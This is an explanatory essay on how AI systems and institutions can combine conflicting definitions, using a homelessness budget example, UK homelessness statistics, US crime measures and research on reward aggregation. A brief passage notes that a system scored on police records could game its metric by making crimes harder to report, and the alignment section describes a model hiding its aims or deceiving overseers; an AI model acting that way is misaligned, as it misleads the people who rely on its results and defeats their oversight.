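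Suppose the principals agree that a household is homeless if its accommodation is unfit to live in and it has no right to stay there. They then consider a family sleeping in a relative's living room.

| | Is the living room unfit to live in? | Does the family lack a right to stay? | Is the family homeless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Principal 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Principal 3 | No | Yes | No |
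| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each principal applies the agreed rule correctly, but the majority's three answers contradict it. *The Theory of Judgment Aggregation* (List, 2012) treats this problem, called the discursive dilemma, as a generalization of Condorcet's paradox. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no procedure can always give consistent answers if it accepts every consistent set of individual judgments, treats all principals equally, and decides each question by the same method from the answers to that question alone.

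The principals could vote only on the two reasons and apply the rule to the results, which would classify the family as homeless although two of the three principals disagree. They could instead vote only on the conclusion and turn the family away, without being able to give a reason that a majority accepts. Voting on reasons also gives principals an incentive to lie. If principal 2 said that the living room was fit to live in, the family would no longer count as homeless, which principal 2 believes is the right result.

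Developers could create the same contradiction by accident if they trained a separate classifier for each question on the majority's answers. Each classifier could be accurate while the system as a whole broke the rule it was meant to apply. Developers can prevent this by training classifiers only for the two reasons and calculating the third answer from their outputs, but this means choosing the procedure that counts the family as homeless.

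### Principals who misreport their definitions

So far, the principals have mostly reported their definitions honestly, but they can gain by lying under some rules. Under the raw sum, the city funds prevention, which takes nobody off the street. Suppose the principal who holds definition 1 claims to hold definition 2. The system then counts definition 2 twice, and the totals become 180 for rehousing and 160 for prevention. The city funds rehousing instead, and 10 people leave the street who would otherwise have stayed there.

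The Borda count, which standard reward-model training approximates, has a similar weakness. With honest rankings from one rater per definition, rehousing beats the mixed programme by 6 points to 5. If the rater who holds definition 1 ranks the mixed programme first and rehousing last, the mixed programme wins by 6 points to 5, and 20 people leave the street instead of 10.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that this problem is very general. If people may have any preferences, then in any decision procedure without an element of chance, one person decides everything, only two outcomes are possible, or someone's best move sometimes depends on what the others do. Gibbard extended the result in 1978 to procedures that use chance. If the city drew a principal at random and adopted their favourite programme, for example, nobody could gain by lying, but the city would never fund the mixed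 programme, and the expected reduction under definition 2 would be only 23, compared with 60 from rehousing.

Some of Gibbard's assumptions are stronger than the city needs. If the system accepts only single-peaked rankings and chooses the middle favourite, nobody gains by misreporting. The system can also ask principals for their definitions and calculate the scores itself, which gives them less room to exaggerate. In this example, none of the three principals could gain under the scaled sum by claiming to count a different combination of the three groups. If they supplied their own scores, the one who holds definition 1 could give the mixed programme 1 and rehousing 0, and the mixed programme would win.

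*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) brought this problem into research on AI objectives. An ordinary assistance game has only one person, who has no reason to mislead the system. With several principals, each has a private reward function, and the system tries to maximize a combination of these functions, such as their sum or their minimum. The principals act first while the system watches, then the system acts for all of them. Each principal wants the system to serve their own reward, so they may act in a way that misrepresents it.

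Exaggeration works well against a system that imitates the average of what it observes. Suppose two officials each show how they would divide a budget. One honestly gives 60 per cent to prevention and the other gives 20, so the system gives 40. If the first official gives 100 per cent instead, the system gives the 60 per cent that the official wanted. In the paper's small simulated grid world, lying did not always help. A person did best by acting honestly when their interests overlapped with the other person's, but did better by misleading the system when their interests were further apart.

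In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that a person can calculate such a misleading demonstration quickly for one common family of learning methods, so the difficulty of the calculation offers little protection. They looked for protection in the consequences of people's own actions. In their model, each person *i* chooses a demonstration to maximize

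β × (reward from their own demonstration) + (expected reward from what the system then does),

where β is the importance of the demonstration relative to the system's later action. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to *M* and β is greater than *M*, nobody gains by lying under any aggregation rule. The reasoning is easiest to follow when everyone makes a single choice. Choosing anything but one's favourite loses at least one point, which counts for more than *M*, while influencing the system can gain at most *M*.

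In the city, each office could first run a pilot with its own money, and the system could infer the office's definition from the programme it chose. To appear to hold definition 2, the office that holds definition 1 would have to pilot rehousing instead of outreach. If the pilot were as large as the main programme, this would leave 30 more people on the street for a gain of 10 from the main budget. Lying therefore benefits the office only if the pilot is less than a third of the size of the main programme.

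Smaller stakes can still help. For a vote among three people on three options, Fickinger and colleagues calculated that the share of possible preferences that give someone a reason to lie falls from a third to a ninth when β rises from 0 to 1. β is probably close to 0 for paid raters, because they rarely have to live with the answers they choose. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was posting racist remarks within a day. They argue that people would have behaved better if the bot had learned from their work accounts.

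Honest demonstrations still reveal only each person's favourite. Suppose one person's rewards for three options are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another's are 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. The second paper's remedy is to let people choose repeatedly and reward them only for options they have not chosen before, so that they work down their own ranking. A city would then have to pilot programmes that each office ranks second or third, which may be too expensive.

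### What comparisons leave out

Even honest comparisons do not record how strongly raters prefer one response to another. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how badly this can affect the result. It assumes that each rater assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and follows the Bradley–Terry model. A parameter β, unrelated to the one in assistance games, sets how reliably raters choose the response they prefer. At β = 5, a rater who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99 per cent of the time, but only 62 per cent of the time if the values are 0.1 and 0.

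Suppose 85 per cent of raters value response A at 0.1 and response B at 0, while the other 15 per cent value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins about 53 per cent of comparisons, so training favours A, even though its average utility is 0.085 and B's is 0.15.

An alignment method's distortion is the highest possible ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. In the example, choosing A gives a ratio of 1.8. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each rater makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2, however many raters take part. At β = 5 the exact bound is 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 39 per cent of the best achievable average utility.

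For large β, the distortion of RLHF is at least about β, twice the unavoidable amount. When developers also keep the model close to its original behaviour during training, as they usually do, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. In some cases it has no limit that depends on β alone.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback matches the best possible bound even with this restriction. It looks for a mix of responses that raters would prefer at least half the time, on average, to any other mix. In the city, it would choose rehousing, which wins every vote. For programmes A, B and C, which beat each other in a cycle, it would choose each with probability one third. The bounds describe worst cases, so they do not measure how much utility an ordinary chatbot loses. Average utility is only one possible goal, and using it in a definitional conflict requires the principals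 to accept a common scale.

Collecting more data from each rater could recover some of the missing information. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. A worst-case rule depends on this distinction. Two comparisons per rater are enough to make it under fairly mild conditions, and how long raters take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

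Recording who holds which definition would also help. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes work by Shirali and colleagues on training one model for several types of user. Under some conditions, the best single model is the one that maximizes the average reward across types, but finding it may require knowing each rater's type, which datasets often omit.

Developers can also fit several reward models to one set of raters instead of looking for a single best model. They can then show users more than one answer, let users choose a model, or sample from the mixture. These approaches suit a chatbot, which can answer different people differently, but they help less when a budget can fund only one programme.

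### Rules that avoid weighing definitions against each other

A system can sometimes rule out options without deciding how much each definition matters. One option dominates another if it is at least as good under every definition and better under at least one. If somebody proposed a fifth programme with reductions of 15, 30 and 40, every principal would agree to discard it, because the mixed programme achieves 20, 35 and 50.

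Even this rule can fail in training. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model may give the lower score to a response that every rater preferred. The model has to fit all comparisons with one limited set of parameters, so fitting other pairs better may mean getting a unanimous pair wrong. Developers could test for this by checking the model's scores on the pairs where all raters agreed.

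The main drawback of discarding dominated options is that several usually remain. None of the city's four programmes dominates another, so the rule eliminates none of them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a system in this position can only apply hidden weights, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a person, and that asking a person about every decision is impractical at scale. This is a serious problem for a chatbot that answers millions of questions, but less so for a yearly budget, since somebody can spend an afternoon choosing among four programmes.

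Another approach is to act only where all the definitions agree, which can mean several things. If the city helps only people who are homeless under all three definitions, it helps only those sleeping outside. When definitions are nested, the cases that fit all of them are the cases that fit the narrowest one, so this apparently cautious rule is the same as using definition 1.

The city could instead require an improvement under all three definitions. Rehousing and the mixed programme both meet this rule, but the rule gives no way to choose between them. If the system waits until every definition favours the same programme, it will spend nothing, which is worse than rehousing under every definition, by 10, 60 and 60 people.

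Requiring unanimous agreement also gives each principal a veto. Gibbard showed that vetoes are hard to avoid. If we keep Arrow's other conditions and relax only the demand for a full ranking, by allowing inconsistent ties, every remaining rule lets some group decide when its members agree and lets each member block a decision when they do not. A veto favours whoever is happiest with the status quo. For example, an office that liked last year's programme could keep it by refusing every alternative.

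A system can also optimize one definition and treat the others as constraints, such as a minimum that a top-ranked principal might set. The table shows what the city would fund if it maximized the reduction under definition 3 while requiring a minimum reduction under definition 1.

| Minimum reduction under definition 1 | Programme | Reduction under definition 3 |
|---|---|---:|
| 0 | Prevention | 140 |
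| 1 to 10 | Rehousing | 60 |
| 11 to 20 | Mixed | 50 |
| 21 to 40 | Street outreach | 0 |

Limits are easier to discuss than weights, because a council can debate whether at least ten people should leave the street. But a small change in a limit can greatly worsen the result under another definition. Raising the minimum from 0 to 1 lowers the result under definition 3 by 80 people, while raising it from 1 to 10 does not lower it further. The council should see these effects before it chooses. Some combinations of limits are also impossible to meet. No programme achieves at least 20 under definition 1 and at least 40 under definition 2, so the system would need an instruction for what to do if the council set both limits.

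Some researchers want to set limits before any aggregation. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes minimum requirements that no AI system may violate, leaves room for different values beyond them, and accepts that they would overrule many of people's actual preferences. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends reporting what a limit forbids, who set it and whether it silences some groups more than others. In the city, a limit based on definition 1 protects people who sleep outside but disadvantages households about to lose their homes.

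### The case against aggregating preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether an AI system that serves many people should aim to satisfy their combined preferences. They first note that a person rating a response may be judging its effect on their own welfare, what is best overall, or whether it meets some standard such as harmlessness. If most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, adding up their answers could measure enjoyment, but it would not show whether the chatbot should write the stories. And if most raters do not notice a form of discrimination, giving everyone equal weight will produce a system that harms the people who do.

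They object that Harsanyi's argument needs utilities that are complete and comparable between people. Some choices may be too different for even one person to rank, and comparisons between people need a moral justification that utility theory does not supply. They also object to building one powerful system that optimizes for all of humanity. The calculation would be intractable, no developer would have an incentive to build such a system impartially, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power.

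They propose that people negotiate standards for each kind of AI system, based on its role, rather than combine their preferences. The standards should be ones nobody could reasonably reject. These might give copyright holders a veto, or give more weight to the people a decision could harm most. For the city's system, the principals might agree that it must not move people out of shelters to improve a count, and that it must tell a family why it refused help.

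Negotiations can fail. If they do, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say, a system could follow the standards people would have agreed to, and people can run separate systems when their disagreement does little harm to others. They also expect people to agree more easily on standards than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. If people cannot agree on standards, they argue, they are even less likely to agree on how much weight to give each person's preferences.

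These replies are more convincing for assistants than for the city's budget. The offices could run separate systems only if the city divided the money between them, and a third of the budget might not pay for a useful programme. A system designed to predict what the principals would have agreed to needs assumptions about their bargaining power, which would act as weights. The principals could also accept both standards above and still want three different programmes.

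Defenders of aggregation can add that some of the objections apply only to a planner for all humanity, since comparing four programmes under three definitions takes a few lines of arithmetic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the procedure a system uses from the standard that makes its decisions right, so they allow a sum or a vote as a practical tool. Their criticism applies most clearly when people treat the highest total as proof that a programme is best.

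The two approaches can work together if the principals negotiate the aggregation rule instead of the programme, ideally before anyone proposes programmes. If they had already seen the city's results, the principal who holds definition 3 would argue for the raw sum, the one who holds definition 2 for the scaled sum, and the one who holds definition 1 for the worst-case rule, which at least takes 20 people off the street. They would be repeating their original argument as an argument about rules. Choosing the rule first would make it harder for them to tell which rule favoured them, though they would still have some idea, because a raw sum usually favours broad definitions.

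## Reporting results under each definition and explaining the gap

Whichever rule the city uses to choose a programme, it can tell each principal what the programme achieves under their own definition and explain why the results differ. This approach, called reported divergence, makes clear that there was more than one definition, though it does not settle whose should govern. Two long-running cases, homelessness in the UK and violent crime in the United States, show that publishing rival figures does little good without a clear explanation.

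### Four nations and their counts

England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each have their own housing laws. The main official figures come from the records authorities keep when they apply those laws, so a law that changes who qualifies for help also changes who is counted.

One of the largest differences comes from the "priority need" test, which favours groups such as families with children, pregnant women and people vulnerable because of ill health. If a healthy single man loses his flat through no fault of his own in Scotland, which abolished the test at the end of 2012, the council must find him settled housing. In England, the council must help him look for somewhere to live, but if he is still homeless after 56 days, it need not house him. In Northern Ireland, he fails the test at the start. In Wales, the result depends on whether he is sleeping rough, because rough sleepers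 have had priority need since October 2022.

The Office for National Statistics brought the four nations' figures together in June 2025.

| | England | Scotland | Wales | Northern Ireland |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Households with a right to settled housing, year to March 2024 | 65,000 | 31,500 | 6,100 | 11,500 |
| Households in temporary accommodation, March 2024 | 117,400 | 16,300 | 6,400 | 5,400 (November 2024) |
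| Priority need test | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time limit for "threatened with homelessness" | 56 days | 2 months | 56 days | 28 days |

England has about ten times Scotland's population but only about twice as many households in the first row. Scotland's rate is therefore about five times as high, but the two countries' laws count different people. England's number leaves out people who fail the priority need test and people whom councils helped at an earlier stage. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference in homelessness, but how much can't be determined from these figures.

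Definitions can also differ within one country. The Government Statistical Service noted in 2019 that the system that recorded drug and alcohol treatment in England classed a patient living in a hostel as having "no housing problem". The housing statistics, however, count hostels as temporary accommodation.

In 2017, the UK's statistics regulator reviewed housing figures with feedback from more than 60 users in 43 organizations. Users found the existing explanations of which figures they could compare "confusing and incoherent", and the existing caveats did not answer their questions. All four nations linked to one another's figures and gave some guidance, but it was inconsistent, and only Scotland's publication compared all four nations.

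In 2019, the Government Statistical Service concluded that a common definition was not feasible in the short term. It recommended consistent guidance for all four nations and a "conceptual framework", a map of the definitions and how they fit together. The interactive tool followed that September. The Service's 2022 version of the tool, *UK official statistics on homelessness*, lists which comparisons are sound for each concept. For example, users can compare the characteristics of homeless households across all four nations, but not the headline totals. They can broadly compare street counts in England and Wales with each other, but not with Scotland's rough sleeping figures, which come from housing applications.

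This is more useful than a general warning, because some of the answers are hard to guess. The Office for National Statistics adds up households in temporary accommodation in England, Scotland and Wales to get about 140,000 for Great Britain, but warns against comparing the three countries' shares of that total. Adding the counts makes sense because all three cover roughly the same thing on the same date, but comparing the shares is misleading because each country's law determines who gets temporary accommodation.

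### What has changed since 2019

The legal definitions have continued to change, but not together. Senedd Cymru's *Homelessness and Social Housing Allocation (Wales) Act 2026* (2026) extends the Welsh limit for being threatened with homelessness from 56 days to six months, and replaces the duty to house people in priority need with a broader one. These provisions were not in force when the Act became law in April 2026. Once they are, the Welsh limit will be more than six times Northern Ireland's, if Northern Ireland keeps its limit at 28 days.

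Scotland's definition may also change. The Office for National Statistics described a plan to lengthen the Scottish limit from two months to six. According to the notes to the Scottish Government's *Housing (Scotland) Act 2025* (2025), ministers will also be able to change the legal meaning of homelessness through regulations, if the Scottish Parliament approves them. Under the Act's commencement rules, that power takes effect by November 2028 at the latest.

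Explanations therefore need to be kept up to date. The tool was last listed as updated on 13 October 2022, five days before Wales gave people sleeping rough priority need. Its advice that trends in priority need are "broadly comparable" between England and Wales does not reflect that change. According to the website, its interactive tools are now under review. The Government Analysis Function's *Housing, homelessness, rough sleeping and planning Work Programme for 2025 to 2026* describes itself as the last in its series, although it includes plans for more detailed Welsh data.

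A common method would not always be an improvement. The Royal Statistical Society's *Definitions and devolution* gives the example of deaths among homeless people. Scottish statisticians can check unclear cases with each of about 30 local authorities, but England has more than 300. With a single method, either England would need unrealistic resources or Scotland would have to accept worse data.

There is little evidence on whether users now understand the figures better. The Royal Statistical Society says the work deepened users' understanding, but gives no measurement. Boreham's slides, *UK homelessness statistics*, report that the developers tried the tool on academics, charities and people with no expertise, but do not include the results. The developers also released an improved version in February 2020 after feedback, according to the Government Statistical Service's *Homelessness harmonisation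 guidance* (2019). The Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026) reports some improvement in how official statisticians explain comparability, but this is a judgement of their explanations and does not test whether readers understand them.

### Did violent crime in the United States rise or fall?

The United States has two national measures of crime. The FBI compiles crimes recorded by police, while the Bureau of Justice Statistics surveys about 240,000 people a year on whether they have been victims of crime. From 2021 to 2022, the police figure for violent crime fell by 2 per cent and the survey figure rose by 75 per cent. *When Crime Statistics Diverge* (Lauritsen and Lopez, 2025) explains how the two measures differ.

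| | Police records | Victim survey |
|---|---|---|
| Violent offences in these figures | Homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault | Rape and sexual assault, robbery and aggravated assault |
| Crimes nobody reported to police | Left out | Included |
| Victims | Anyone | People aged 12 or over in households, so not homeless people or prisoners |
| Period | Crimes committed during the year | Crimes described in that year's interviews, which cover the previous six months |
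| Estimation | The FBI fills in for missing police agencies | A sample represents the population |

Even within one survey, the size of the rise depends heavily on how violence is defined. The 75 per cent rise is in serious violence, which excludes simple assault (broadly, an attack without a weapon or serious injury). With simple assault included, the rate rose from 16.5 to 23.5 per 1,000 people, or about 42 per cent.

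Unreported crime is the main reason the survey usually gives higher rates than police figures. But it cannot by itself explain why one measure rose and the other fell. If victims reported the same share of crimes in both years, reported crime and total crime would change by the same percentage. For reporting to explain the whole gap, the share reported would have had to fall by 44 per cent in one year, for example from 50 to 28 per cent of crimes.

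Timing explains some of the gap. Serious violence increased in the second half of 2021, but many victims did not describe those crimes to an interviewer until 2022. Lauritsen and Lopez put the 2021 rate at 4.7 per 1,000 by date of interview and 6.1 by date of the crime. A 75 per cent rise from 4.7 gives about 8.2, which is only 35 per cent above 6.1. This comparison shows the effect of the low starting point only roughly, because using crime dates would also change the 2022 figure.

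Sampling adds more uncertainty. In 2023, the survey's rate for serious violence reported to police was 3.8 per 1,000, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.9 to 4.7. If two years had independent errors of that size, chance alone could produce an apparent change of about 1.3 per 1,000, or a third of the rate.

In 2021, the FBI stopped accepting data in an older format, and the share of the population covered by reporting agencies fell from about 95 to 65 per cent. The FBI had to estimate the rest, so the starting point for the 2 per cent fall in the police figure was less certain than usual.

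Lauritsen and Lopez do not estimate how much of the gap each cause explains, and no federal office investigated it. Matching the measures more closely does not always remove the gap. For 2020, the survey's rate for crimes reported to police, counted by the date of the crime, was 2.4 per 1,000, while the police rate was 3.8. The two measures agree much better over longer periods, and both show a large fall in serious violence since the early 1990s.

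An AI system told to "reduce violent crime" in 2022 could have looked moderately successful or disastrous, depending on whether it was judged by police records or a victimization survey. A system scored on police records would also have an incentive to make crimes harder to report, which could improve its score without lowering the survey's count of victims.

### What a useful statement contains

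A statement that explains rival figures should give each definition and its result, then the size and cause of the gap. It should list comparisons to avoid, as the UK tool does. When somebody acts on the figures, it should also give the definition they used, who chose it and why, and what would change that choice.

Suppose the city council chose definition 2 before seeing any forecasts, and the AI system therefore recommends rehousing. The city could publish this statement before it spends the money:

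| Item | The city's statement |
|---|---|
| Definitions | Definition 1 counts people sleeping outside. Definition 2 adds people in temporary accommodation. Definition 3 also adds people about to lose their homes. |
| Results | We expect the count to fall from 100 to 90 under definition 1, from 500 to 440 under definition 2, and from 1,000 to 940 under definition 3. |
| Size and cause of the gap | The reductions are 10, 60 and 60. Definition 2 shows 50 more than definition 1 because 50 fewer people will be in temporary accommodation. Definition 3 shows no further reduction because rehousing does not help people about to lose their homes. |
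| Comparisons to avoid | Do not compare our street count with another city's total under definition 2. The equal reductions under definitions 2 and 3 do not make rehousing equally good under both. Prevention would achieve 140 under definition 3. |
| Definition acted on | Definition 2, which favours rehousing. |
| Who chose it and why | The council, because it approved the money for people who have already lost their homes. |
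| What would change the choice | A forecast that another programme would achieve more than 60 under definition 2, or a council vote to use another definition. Definition 1 would lead to street outreach and definition 3 to prevention. |

The last row separates new facts from a new decision about the definition. A caseworker with better forecasts could challenge the programme without challenging the council's definition, and an advocate for people sleeping outside would know to ask for a vote on the definition.

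All of the gap in this example comes from definitions, because the city's counts are exact. A real city would also have to report how much of the gap might come from errors, such as people the street count missed. Otherwise, the principals might argue about definitions when they need a better count, or pay for a better count that cannot settle their disagreement.

### AI evaluations and raters who disagree

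Developers can report an AI system's test scores in the same way. Suppose a model identifies homeless people by looking them up in the city's database of temporary accommodation. It finds all 400 people in that accommodation and nobody else. Under definition 1, it finds none of the 100 homeless people. Under definition 2, it finds 80 per cent, and under definition 3, 40 per cent. The average of the three scores is also 40 per cent, but a reader who saw only the average wouldn't know that the model misses everyone sleeping outside.

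Some studies already report results under each definition. Obermeyer and colleagues trained health-care models on three labels and showed which patients each model would select, so a hospital could see what it would gain and lose by changing the label. Aguilera Briones assessed claims about artificial general intelligence and gave a separate verdict under each family of definitions.

Developers can report results under each definition only if the test data preserve the disagreement. Suppose a third of the raters hold each of the city's three definitions, and developers ask them whether various people are homeless. All the raters say yes for someone sleeping outside, two thirds say yes for someone in temporary accommodation, and one third say yes for someone about to lose their home. If the developers keep only the majority's answer, the labels match definition 2 exactly. If 60 per cent of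 the raters held definition 1, the labels would match definition 1 instead. Either way, the finished dataset would not show that anyone had chosen a definition.

Keeping the vote shares is better, but they are easy to misread. A model trained on them might give someone in temporary accommodation a score of 0.67 because the raters, though all certain, were using different definitions. A reader could mistake that score for doubt about the person's circumstances, and careless raters could also produce it.

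Developers can tell these cases apart by grouping each rater's answers under an anonymous code. A rater who holds definition 1 will say no to everyone in temporary accommodation, while a careless rater's answers will follow no such pattern. Asking raters for their definition, or recording the criterion they applied, is safer still. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset with such a record, so they could compare a model trained on the mixture with models trained on each criterion alone.

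Reporting a separate score for each definition requires more data. If only 10 of 100 raters hold a definition, the margin of error for that group will be about three times as large as for the whole pool. Developers can recruit more raters from small groups, but they first have to know that the groups exist.

Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges also disagree about definitions, even when they apply the same specification. A single pass rate based on the judges' majority vote hides disputes such as the one over the home-school curriculum. Publishing each judge's pass rate, with a few cases on which they disagreed, would help a developer decide whether to rewrite the specification.

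A chatbot can use the same approach. If someone asks how many people in the city are homeless, it can reply that 100 sleep outside, that the total is 500 including people in temporary accommodation, and that it is 1,000 also including those about to lose their homes. This takes one sentence, and the user doesn't have to answer a clarifying question first. It works less well when the answer is long or there are many possible definitions, because the chatbot then has to choose which ones to mention, and the user still won't see the ones it leaves out.

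### Competing meanings of "AI alignment"

AI alignment researchers disagree about what "alignment" means. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three concepts that share the name.

| Concept | What should be aligned | With what | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | The developers' intentions | A model ignores an instruction |
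| Social judiciousness | AI systems as people use them | An outside social or moral standard | A recommendation system gets the clicks its designers wanted but increases polarization |
| Takeover avoidance | What very capable future systems aim for | Aims that do not involve taking control from people | A system hides its aims until nobody can stop it |

Jha and colleagues argue that work on one concept can set back another. For example, training a model to invent fewer facts reduces the misinformation it spreads, which is good for social judiciousness. But people worried about an AI takeover may object if the same work gives the model a better understanding of its own situation, because a model with hidden aims could use that understanding to deceive its overseers. Training a model to keep offensive or suspicious content out of its written reasoning may please users, but it may also teach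 the model to hide its intentions.

These are arguments about what could happen. Jha and colleagues do not measure how often reducing invented facts makes a model better at deception, and they list this question for future experiments. They also accept that some work, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, helps in several ways.

They go further and argue that no single ideal can unify the three concepts if progress on one can harm another, but that does not follow. Short waits and thorough examinations can both be parts of good hospital care, even though longer examinations lengthen the queue. The examples do support the narrower conclusion that a researcher who reports only that a method "improves alignment" may be leaving out a harm that matters to someone else.

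The paper therefore recommends that researchers state what they are aligning and what they are aligning it with, and use narrower terms for what they measure. It also recommends that they explain the differences between these concepts to policymakers. The European Union's AI Act, for example, mentions alignment with human intent, but an audit for demographic bias would be little help in determining whether a model could copy itself to other computers. A developer could follow this advice by reporting a training method's effect on each of the three concepts and writing "not measured" for any it did not test.

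### Choosing, cherry-picking and unread caveats

Reporting results under each definition does not settle which action to take. The city can publish three results for rehousing, but it has only one budget, and the principal who wanted prevention still does not get it. Reporting therefore has to accompany one of the other approaches, such as a precedence rule or a vote. It can still affect the decision if the agent states its assumption and shares its forecasts early enough, rather than waiting until its final report. Principals who compare the forecasts may find that they can accept the same programme, or that they need to ask the council to change the definition.

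Another objection is that people will pick whichever figure they like. All four of the city's programmes reduce homelessness under at least one definition, so an office could advertise any of them as a success. After street outreach, it could truthfully announce a 40 per cent fall in the number of people sleeping outside, without mentioning that the total under definition 2 had not changed.

American politicians had a similar choice of crime figures. Criminologists published an explanation of the gap in October 2023, titled "Did Violent Crime Go Up or Down? Yes, It Did," but the conflicting measures still caused arguments throughout the 2024 presidential campaign. Even so, withholding one of the measures would have hidden real information about crime. The FBI made the dispute worse in 2024 by revising its figures without explaining why. Lauritsen and Lopez want the Bureau of Justice Statistics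 to take over the reporting of police data and explain notable gaps between the two measures every year. An official explanation released with the figures might work better than one from outside researchers, though nobody has tested this.

As a further protection, the city can name its main definition before the results arrive. The council would then judge the programme by definition 2 every year and publish the other two results in the same table. An office could still quote the figure it preferred, but journalists and other principals could easily find the ones it left out. If the council later changed its main definition, it should publish that year's results under both the old and the new one.

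The hardest objection to answer is that few people read long caveats. The UK's experience supports this objection, since the users who complained in 2017 already had explanatory notes. The Office for National Statistics now puts its warning against direct comparisons among the main points at the top of its article. The city could likewise begin with a short summary: "Rehousing should leave 60 fewer people homeless, counting those in temporary accommodation. Ten fewer people will be sleeping outside. It will not help people who are about to lose their homes." Anyone who wanted the reasons could then read the full statement.

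The city could also test the summary by showing one group of residents the headline figure alone and another group the three-sentence version, then asking both whether the programme helps people about to lose their homes. If the second group answered no more accurately, the city would need to rewrite the summary. The same test would suit an AI agent's reports to its principals, and the agent could easily draft several versions to compare.
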